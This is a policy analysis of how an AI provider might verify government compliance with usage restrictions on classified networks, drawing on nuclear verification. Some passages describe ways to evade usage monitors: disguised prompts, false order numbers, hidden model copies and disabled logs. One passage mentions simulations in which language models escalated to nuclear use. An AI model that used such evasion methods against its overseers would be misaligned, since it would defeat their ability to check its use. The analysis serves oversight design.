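All 10 had nonetheless taken at least one step towards governing AI responsibly, and nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance. The two findings are compatible because an organisation can have a committee for AI in general without placing matching requirements on a particular system.

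The survey covered 10 cases out of at least 378 that the department had reported, and GAO warned that its results do not generalise. Even if GAO had drawn the 10 at random, a result of four out of 10 would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The cases would be even weaker evidence about the whole department if respondents had influenced which ones GAO saw, since few offices would volunteer their worst project. A small sample can still show that something happens. At least three people answering for a Pentagon AI system did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring its outputs, though this does not mean that nobody would.

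The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before most of the agreements to put commercial language models on classified networks. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, which may be the most relevant answer for a verifier. An office with three specialists and no tools on the network could not read the 1,009 daily flags in the earlier example, which needed four or five full-time reviewers.

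### Reports that Congress might require

Congress can order an agency to report on its AI, and it usually does so through the annual defence act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, including one for a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists three for the intelligence agencies. One calls for security guidance for their AI systems, another requires them to track how well their AI performs, and the third sets testing standards for publicly available models they run in classified environments. These rules concern the security and quality of a model more than what people do with it.

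Another provision is closer to a usage check. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees when it waives the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons. A committee could compare these notices with a provider's restriction on weapons, but the provider has no right to see them.

The 2027 defense authorization bill could go further. The House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That change would cover more of what a language model does for a military staff. By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National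 Defense Authorization*), but there was no common text.

*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Foushee, 2026), proposed in June, would add to the House bill a review of the Pentagon's AI risks, including those from domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The secretary would report to Congress within 180 days and publish an unclassified summary 30 days later. The amendment would also bar the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if the police did it. Every year the secretary would have to certify that the prohibitions "remain appropriately calibrated to current risk". The secretary could truthfully certify this without anyone having checked a log, because the certification covers whether the rules are suitable, not whether anyone obeyed them.

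Under a Senate bill from October, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would report to the Pentagon on their security, on who can access the model weights and on worrying behaviour by their models. They would confirm every 90 days that the information was still accurate and report serious incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours. The bill suggests that Congress may be willing to set short deadlines and require regular certification. In return, a provider could reasonably ask the agency to certify every 90 days that it had kept to the restrictions and to name the official who checked.

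### Whistleblowers

Three layers of Baker and colleagues' plan depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. All three could reveal things a log cannot, such as a copy of the model on an undeclared server or an analyst who routinely enters a false order number.

Like a cleared inspector, a person who sees misuse on a classified network cannot simply tell the provider, but US law provides other ways to report it. Under a 1998 act, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law involving classified information, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the complaint does not reach the committees this way, the person may contact them directly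 after telling the inspector general and following instructions for doing so securely. Another law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress, an inspector general or GAO, with separate rules for intelligence work.

The intelligence route can fail when the director of national intelligence withholds a complaint, as happened in its best-known use. In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director did not forward it, because Justice Department lawyers had concluded that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general then told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it about six weeks after the whistleblower had filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following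 April.

A breach of a usage restriction could fail the same test more easily. If the law allows an agency to search purchased location data and only the provider's contract forbids it, an analyst may have no violation of law to report. Most analysts will not have read the contract either. The provider could deal with both problems by asking the agency to copy the restrictions into its written rules for users. Every user would then know the limits, and breaking them would be misconduct under the agency's rules as well as a contract dispute with the provider.

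Whistleblowing works best against large programmes. If each person who knows about a breach has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 14% when three people know and 92% when 50 know. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they rarely do. Colleagues who have all heard the same lawyer call a practice legal may all stay silent. The agency can also limit how many people know by placing the work in a programme with its own access list. Even after someone reports a breach, an overseer must still find the records to check the claim, because the person may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

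### Interviews and intelligence

A cleared overseer can interview insiders without waiting for one to come forward. The overseer could ask ten system administrators, separately, how many servers run the model, who has a login and what happens when the logging system fails. Honest answers should agree on the main points, so the overseer can investigate any contradictions. Interviews are cheap and need no new hardware.

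The agency can weaken interviews by choosing who is available, putting an official in the room or preparing answers in advance, as the Pantex staff did for their British visitors. Even without prepared answers, people are careful when their career and clearance are at stake. The contract or, better, a law could let the overseer choose names from the full list of account holders and talk to them alone, and could protect them from punishment for what they say. But an interviewer who asks only "Have you broken the rule?" will learn little from a user who doesn't think they have. Questions about ordinary facts work better because most people have no reason to hide those facts.

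Intelligence gathering is the verification layer that transfers worst from states to companies. A state can check on a rival without permission, using satellites, intercepted messages and agents, but a company that spied on its own government's classified work would be committing a crime. It can lawfully use news reports, procurement records, court filings and freedom of information requests. These sources have revealed both the Pentagon's AI contracts and Central Command's use of Claude after the ban. But they turn up what happens to leak or what a court orders released, usually months late, so finding no violations in them is not evidence that an agency has complied.

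### A review body inside the provider

A 2026 proposal would create an overseer within an AI company and sets two standards for work with governments. A person must control each decision to use force against a target, and nobody may use the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless specific facts already justify investigating them. A seven-member review body would judge contracts against these standards, with four members from the AI research division, two from the division that sells to the public sector, and one independent expert.

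The body would review any contract that might involve targeting or profiling before the company signed it, normally within 10 business days. It could not block a contract. If the chief executive refused to act on a finding and most members stood by that finding, the company would count the override in an annual report to its AI staff. A large enough majority could also take its concerns to the board, although the drafter included that power partly as something to give up in negotiations.

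The proposal gives the body no access of its own to classified records. If a government insisted on "all lawful uses", the company would demand the legal memoranda that explain why the planned uses are lawful. For weapons, a neutral auditor accepted by both sides would verify compliance. Both would be hard to obtain, because the memoranda may be secret and the auditor would face the same clearance and need-to-know rules as a provider's own inspectors. The proposal also requires covered uses to run in a cloud where the company can monitor and suspend the model, but the White House memorandum of June 2026 appears to rule this out for US national security agencies. Closed networks would get only models from which the company had removed general targeting and profiling abilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worthwhile. This is a very demanding standard when a state holds the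 weights and can retrain them.

Management could change or abolish the body only after giving the AI staff 30 days' notice and telling them about any unresolved findings. This protects the body only if employees care about the subject and the company is afraid to lose them. Staff pressure has had mixed results at Google. After staff protests in 2018, the company gave up its part in the Pentagon's Maven project and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025 despite objections from many of its staff. The company's chief scientist would also appoint the body's members, so a new chief scientist could weaken it without abolishing it.

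The proposal relies on attorney–client privilege to keep the body's deliberations out of court, because a company lawyer would take part. This may not work, since US courts generally ask whether people were seeking legal advice, and a lawyer's presence alone does not establish that. If it did work, outsiders would see only the findings the company chose to release. The body could make a provider more careful about what it signs, but on a closed network the body would learn about actual use only what the neutral auditor could tell it.

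### Comparing the overseers

| Overseer | Independence from the agency | Access to secret use | Speed | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Partial: the president can dismiss, and the secretary can stop some audits | Broad, unless the secretary objects | Months to years | The public version of a report, if any |
| Congressional committee | High, but subject to party politics | Broad, except for the most secret programmes | Days for a letter, years for an investigation | What members may say in public |
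| GAO | High | Weak for intelligence work | About two years for the October 2026 report | A public report |
| Pentagon AI office | None | Depends on what other units tell it | Potentially days | What the agency wants it to know |
| Whistleblower | Depends on the person | Whatever the person saw | Weeks to reach Congress | Usually nothing directly |
| Provider's review body | High, though it answers to the provider's management | Contract papers and an auditor's conclusion | 10 to 20 business days for a contract | Its findings, in full |

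The overseers with the best access have the least reason to answer a provider's question, so the provider should try to settle the question and the form of the answer in advance. The contract could commit the agency to ask its inspector general for a yearly review of one narrow question, such as whether each of 300 randomly chosen searches for a person was authorized by a valid order. The agency would then tell the provider how many searches had a valid order, how many did not, and how many the reviewers could not resolve. The inspector general could decline, since the office chooses most of its own work, and the secretary could stop the review.

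A requirement in law would be firmer. GAO began its review of Responsible AI because a Senate committee had requested one in its report on the 2025 defence bill. A similar passage could ask GAO or an inspector general to examine compliance with usage restrictions on classified networks. The provider would have to persuade a committee to include it, and might then wait a long time for the results. GAO started its Responsible AI audit in September 2024 and published the results 25 months later, after the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from one company's models to another's.

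## Which lessons from warheads fit AI and which do not

Warhead inspectors come from another state and report to it, so they cannot ask the host's inspector general or legislature to read the secrets for them, as an AI provider can. But they have several advantages that a provider lacks, so the provider cannot simply copy their methods. The table sorts lessons from warhead verification, and from nuclear arms control more broadly, by how well they fit a usage restriction on a classified network.

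| Lesson | Does it fit AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree detailed procedures before the first visit | Yes | A cautious host refuses whatever the agreement leaves open |
| Start with a limited system and strengthen it | Yes | Both sides can practise on less sensitive records |
| Rehearse with invented parties | Yes | Invented logs are cheap and give nothing away |
| Design the checking equipment jointly | With changes | The provider wants to keep its classifier secret |
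| Release only a pass or fail | With changes | People must review the classifier's flags first |
| Compare the item with a genuine one | With changes | This identifies a model but not a forbidden request |
| Account for everything declared | With changes | Misuse removes nothing from the account |
| Keep a chain of custody until the job is done | With changes | The job has no end, and copying a model is easy |
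| Look for physical traces of secret activity | No | A copied model scatters no particles |
| Offer inspections in return | Hardly | The provider has no secret operations of the same kind |
| Treat a refusal as a warning | Only if the contract limits refusals | Agencies routinely withhold secret information |

### Physical measurements

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear treaties rely on physical measurements, which experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has nothing comparable. Its example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and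 the SS-25 only one.

This comparison makes warhead verification sound more advanced than it is. Treaty inspectors have mostly counted objects. Under New START, which limited US and Russian long-range weapons until it expired in February 2026, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the objects inside without seeing their design (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The comparison also leaves out what a verifier can measure in AI. A hash identifies a model file far more reliably than gamma-ray measurements identify a bomb, and a replay can sometimes reproduce an answer exactly.

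Fujimoto and Benz mainly ask how to predict whether a military AI system will do something catastrophic. They cite simulations in which language models playing national decision-makers sometimes escalated a conflict suddenly and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Nobody can yet rule out such behaviour by inspecting a model's weights. But a provider checking a usage restriction needs to know what people did with the model last quarter, and records can supply much of that evidence.

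Fujimoto and Benz also propose a physical measurement, the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. This might help with a treaty on new weapons, but a forbidden request may occupy one chip for only a few seconds. Their argument is strongest about purpose, which no instrument can measure.

### Accounting for purpose

Nuclear inspectors also have to check what something is used for, because the same material can fuel a power station or a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through accounting. A state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it to look for a shortfall. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a discrepancy of a few grams does not matter much. The method works because putting plutonium into a bomb removes it from the store.

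Using an AI answer for a forbidden purpose leaves no such shortfall, because the answer stays in the log however the analyst uses it. AI also has no threshold equivalent to the eight kilograms, since a single answer that gives a journalist's home address can break the restriction. Baker lists checks on the use of information technology among the tasks for which nuclear arms control has no precedent.

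Baker is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about AI treaties. Baker's report examines systems for verifying bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on them, and bans on testing them. The strongest widely used system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than tasks states have already managed.

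That conclusion applies only to rules on training large models with thousands of chips. Inspectors would check compliance with these rules through mechanisms built into the chips. The conclusion gives some support to identifying models and accounting for servers on a classified network, but none to the idea that a verifier can judge a prompt. The track record is also incomplete, as Baker acknowledges, because the public would not know about a violation that a state had successfully hidden.

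### Hidden copies

The IAEA's early inspections covered only declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the facilities being inspected, and it came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A government agency could similarly hide a second copy of a model in the server rack next to the one being inspected.

After Iraq, the IAEA began to take environmental samples, because uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles. Dozens of states also gave inspectors more access to undeclared places. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips. By Baker's count, the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries, in three of them mainly because of information from intelligence agencies. An AI provider cannot look for particles or rely on tips from an intelligence service.

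A provider can, however, learn from how the IAEA's system grew. It first covered only research reactors, then covered all declared facilities, and finally expanded to searching for secret ones. According to Baker, states accepted stricter inspections partly because they had already experienced milder ones. Some improvements came quickly because existing agreements already allowed them, while those that each state had to ratify took years longer.

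An agency and a provider could test a check on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified data, before moving it to a classified network. Their contract could also let a joint technical group add new methods without a new negotiation each time.

### A task that continues

Dismantling a warhead is a one-time task. Once inspectors have accounted for the parts, the host would have to build another warhead to undo the result. A clean report on AI use covers only one quarter, and by the next the agency may have new staff, a new model and new orders. Usage checks therefore have to be repeated, which makes them more like the IAEA's routine inspections of power stations than like the UK–Norway exercises.

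Repeated checks help the verifier detect a breach that continues. If each quarterly check has a 30% chance of detecting it and the checks are independent, the chance of detecting it within two years, or eight checks, is 1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 94%. The checks may not be independent, because a user who has learned to evade the classifier can do so every quarter. A one-time breach gets only one check unless reviewers return to the old log.

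A continuing check will eventually coincide with a crisis. The negotiators of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, expected this and let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces for safety. The understanding was that each side would do so rarely and only in a crisis. An agency might want a similar right during a military operation. The verifier would lose less than under START I, because the system could keep recording and reviewers could read the log afterwards.

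### A host that wants to be inspected

In 2005 the United Kingdom offered to work on verification with any state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had no nuclear weapons, and Norway became its partner. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, partly attributes this to domestic politics. The governing Labour Party was divided over nuclear weapons, and more than a quarter of its members of Parliament voted in 2007 against the government's plan to keep them. Research on verification gave the leadership something to offer the sceptics.

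The United Kingdom was a willing host for the UK–Norway exercises, but it did not open its real arsenal, and Plant notes that its actual warhead reductions went unverified. The exercises are therefore evidence about a state that wanted verification research to succeed, which is easier for a state to want than inspection of its own weapons.

The UK-Norway Initiative recorded the view of delegates from 13 countries at a 2011 workshop in London that inspectors and hosts both want a verification system to succeed, because a failure could damage the host's international reputation. An agency that dislikes an AI usage restriction has an incentive to want the check to fail, because the restriction would then stay in the contract but nobody could enforce it.

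The agency is also part of the government that makes the provider's laws, so the provider could be legally forced to supply it. An inspecting state does not face a similar risk that its host will requisition its equipment. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth warned Anthropic in February that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

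Nuclear-armed states can also trade inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors because each wanted to see the other's missiles. When other states worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear-armed states volunteered their own commercial plants for inspection. An AI provider runs no secret military operations to open in return.

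The Pentagon does want to check how an AI provider designs its models. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A provider could let cleared government engineers watch how it trains and tests each national security model, and ask in return for a check on how the Pentagon uses it. The offer would be worth less than a missile inspection, because the Pentagon already tests every new version and could make closer access a condition of buying.

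A provider's remaining leverage is that its model may be hard to replace. In February a senior official admitted to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications, but by September most of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other models. A provider that wants a check should therefore negotiate it before delivery. Its position would be stronger still if Congress required the same check of every supplier, because the agency could not avoid it by switching.

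### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's central argument is that AI companies should not have the authority to decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elects an AI company's managers. As Stone reported for Reuters, Michael told a technology conference in March that the Pentagon would not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" that went beyond what Congress had passed. In February, Reuters had reported that Pentagon officials thought they should be free to use commercial AI as long as they complied with American law. If every supplier added its own rules, officers would also have to remember which tasks were allowed on which model, and the rules could change whenever a company changed its management.

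The Pentagon also fears that a model could fail when soldiers depend on it. Michael said he had found dozens of restrictions in Biden administration contracts covering commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. For example, users could not plan an operation that might lead to explosions. Michael said that if someone broke the terms, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The institute argued that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

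Unclear cases make this worse. A senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that both of Anthropic's restrictions had a considerable grey area around them. The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed something similar at a December 2025 meeting, saying the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception.

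The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander under attack cannot wait for an executive to answer the phone.

### The providers' reply

Anthropic replies that it never asked to make military decisions. Amodei said publicly in February that those decisions belong to the government and that the company had not objected to any particular operation. In a January email to Michael, he based the proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. A manufacturer can reasonably say where its product is unsafe, and Anthropic thought Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare.

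This reasoning works less well for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, which is a claim about reliability. But it also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgment about what the law should be, and the Pentagon argues that such judgments belong to Congress.

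The better reply is that a contract binds only a government that chooses to sign it. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon accepted written restrictions from OpenAI almost as soon as it had broken with Anthropic, although OpenAI tied several of its limits to existing law. The Pentagon therefore does not object to every limit in a contract, and the dispute is about limits that go further than the law.

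The argument from democratic authority would also support a check if Congress required one. Congress is as much a part of elected government as the Pentagon, and Michael's position would not entitle the Pentagon to refuse a legally required check.

### A check that only reports

A monitor that only records requests for later review cannot block a request in the middle of a battle, which addresses much of the Pentagon's fear of a sudden stop. The Claude Gov monitor, which could not block anything, is a partial precedent. According to the California court, Michael complained in his memo on the risks of Anthropic about hidden biases, backdoors and the disabling of the model, but not about this monitor. However, the monitor's scores stayed with the host, so the precedent does not show that the Pentagon would release a result.

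The engineers would still have to decide what the model should do when the recording equipment fails. If it stops whenever the log stops, the check could halt an operation after all. But if it keeps running, an agency could switch off the log before breaking a rule. One compromise is to keep the model running, record when each gap starts and ends, and limit the total time without a log. A limit of 0.1% would allow nearly nine hours a year, and exceeding it would make that quarter's check incomplete.

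If the provider can terminate the contract after a report gives a bad result, it still has some power over future operations, as AFPI's argument implies. The contract could limit this power with a long notice period and a rule that no termination takes effect during a declared operation. Unclear cases become easier to handle, because lawyers can discuss them at the end of the quarter instead of during a mission.

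The objection about authority would remain, because a reporting check measures the government's conduct against a company's rule. No change to the equipment will satisfy an official who rejects that rule. The agency may also see the report as a threat to its reputation. To reduce that risk, the contract could require that each result go to the agency's inspector general and the provider at the same time, and forbid either side to publish it for 60 days.

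### What can follow a failed or unclear check

If the result for one quarter is a fail, or reviewers cannot resolve, say, 12 of the 300 cases they examined, the provider would probably begin by asking questions. Even this is delicate on a classified network. The senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. The contract could prevent such misunderstandings by attaching a fixed list of questions to every failed or unclear result, so that sending the list would express no opinion about the operation.

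False answers can be useful if the questioner has something to compare them with. According to Baker, Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A provider will rarely have such an independent document, because the agency holds nearly all the records.

A second check adds information only if it differs from the first. Rerunning the same classifier on the same log will flag much the same requests, so the second check needs new reviewers, a different classifier or the documents behind the unresolved cases. Secrecy limits the choice of reviewers. If only six people have access to a programme and four of them work on it, the agency may have nobody independent to send.

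The provider could also **refer the result to an overseer**. But it may know little, perhaps only that the agency failed in the third quarter, and an inspector general cannot do much with that. The cleared reviewers know which records caused the failure, so the contract should authorise them to send the record numbers directly to the overseer over a classified channel.

Termination is the strongest step a provider can take alone, but secrecy weakens it. The provider could not tell its employees or the public exactly why it was leaving, while the agency would be free to give its own account. On a closed network, the model would also keep running until the host deleted it, and the provider would need another check to confirm the deletion. Withholding the next version is a milder option. It interrupts no operation, and it hurts the agency more as the old model falls behind, unless the agency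 can easily buy a replacement.

If a provider sued an agency for breaching its usage restrictions, the government could ask the court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a contract dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy had cancelled 20 years earlier. The contractors' defence depended on secrets that no court could examine, so the justices let neither side recover money from the other. A provider whose case depended on such secrets would also have no remedy. If it had sold its model through a defence contractor, it might not even have a contract with the agency to sue under.

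Courts are also reluctant to intervene during a war. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A provider can reduce its dependence on secret evidence by tying consequences to the unclassified result. For example, the contract could require twice as many inspections after two failed or missing answers in a year. A court could enforce that term without learning what the agency had done.

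### When a refusal is informative

When a state refuses inspectors under a treaty, other governments notice and can respond with sanctions or other pressure. Syria and Iran have both left IAEA requests for information unanswered. Baker suggests that such silence may show how hard it is to invent a credible cover story. But silence is not always a strong enough signal to bring about an inspection. The IAEA rarely demands special inspections, because by custom it first needs credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a building there that news reports described as a nuclear reactor.

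A refusal by an intelligence agency is weaker evidence of a violation because such agencies normally refuse checks. Suppose a verifier initially estimates a 10% chance that an agency is breaking the rules. If 5% of honest agencies and 80% of dishonest ones would refuse a particular check, a refusal raises that estimate to 64%. If 70% of honest agencies and 90% of dishonest ones would refuse, it rises only to 12.5%.

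Refusals would be more informative if the contract made them unnecessary for an honest agency. The contract could list the permitted reasons for refusing, require a named official to sign each refusal, and let the agency withhold at most 2% of the sampled records. The agency would agree to these terms only if it expected to meet them. If it later refused for a reason not on the list, it would be departing from its own plan, and an overseer could ask what had changed.

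### An exercise for AI

One method transfers from warheads to AI almost unchanged. An AI company and a government agency could copy the UK–Norway exercises, with their invented countries, swapped roles and harmless material, by using an invented log:

1. Planners invent a country, an agency that studies ferry traffic and a company that supplies its AI model. The contract lets the agency trace foreign smugglers but forbids it to trace the country's own citizens.
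2. Employees of a real AI company play the agency, and real government officials play the company's inspectors. Each group has to work with the constraints that it usually sees from the other side.
3. The hosts spend a week using an openly available model on invented passenger records. Software adds many thousands of ordinary requests to the log.
4. An umpire tosses a coin and secretly tells the hosts either to comply or to cheat. Cheating hosts must trace ten citizens, and they may disguise their prompts, enter false order numbers or run a second copy of the model.
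5. Halfway through, the umpire announces a military crisis, and the hosts may suspend the check for as long as the contract allows.
6. The inspectors report a pass, a fail or an unclear result, and estimate the probability of a breach. Only then does the umpire reveal what the hosts did.

The secret instruction to cheat would test evasion, which the UK–Norway exercises did not. The probability estimates would be more precise than a phrase such as "high confidence". If inspectors who say they are 90% sure are right only six times in ten, the organisers will know that the procedure makes inspectors overconfident.

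The student exercises that King's College London helped to run offer a model for collecting the data. According to the UK-Norway Initiative, the students first attended lectures and a briefing on their rights and duties, so that confusion about the rules would not distort the results. Researchers then gathered data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and participants' comments during play. Delegates at the London workshop warned that results could differ with the players' culture and experience, so the AI exercise should include people from several companies and agencies.

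A few runs of the exercise would reveal unclear contract terms and missing procedures, but they would not give a reliable detection rate. If inspectors caught eight out of ten cheating hosts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Invented records are also tidier than real ones, and the players' contracts and careers are not at stake.

OpenMined's 2024 pilot also used harmless material, but it did not include a hostile host. A closer precedent is the practice inspections for chemical weapons that British officials held at government facilities. The officials gave their analysis to treaty negotiators in 1990, more than two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Plant writes that a practice inspection of this kind also gave the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which later built the detector with Norway, its first real experience of verification.
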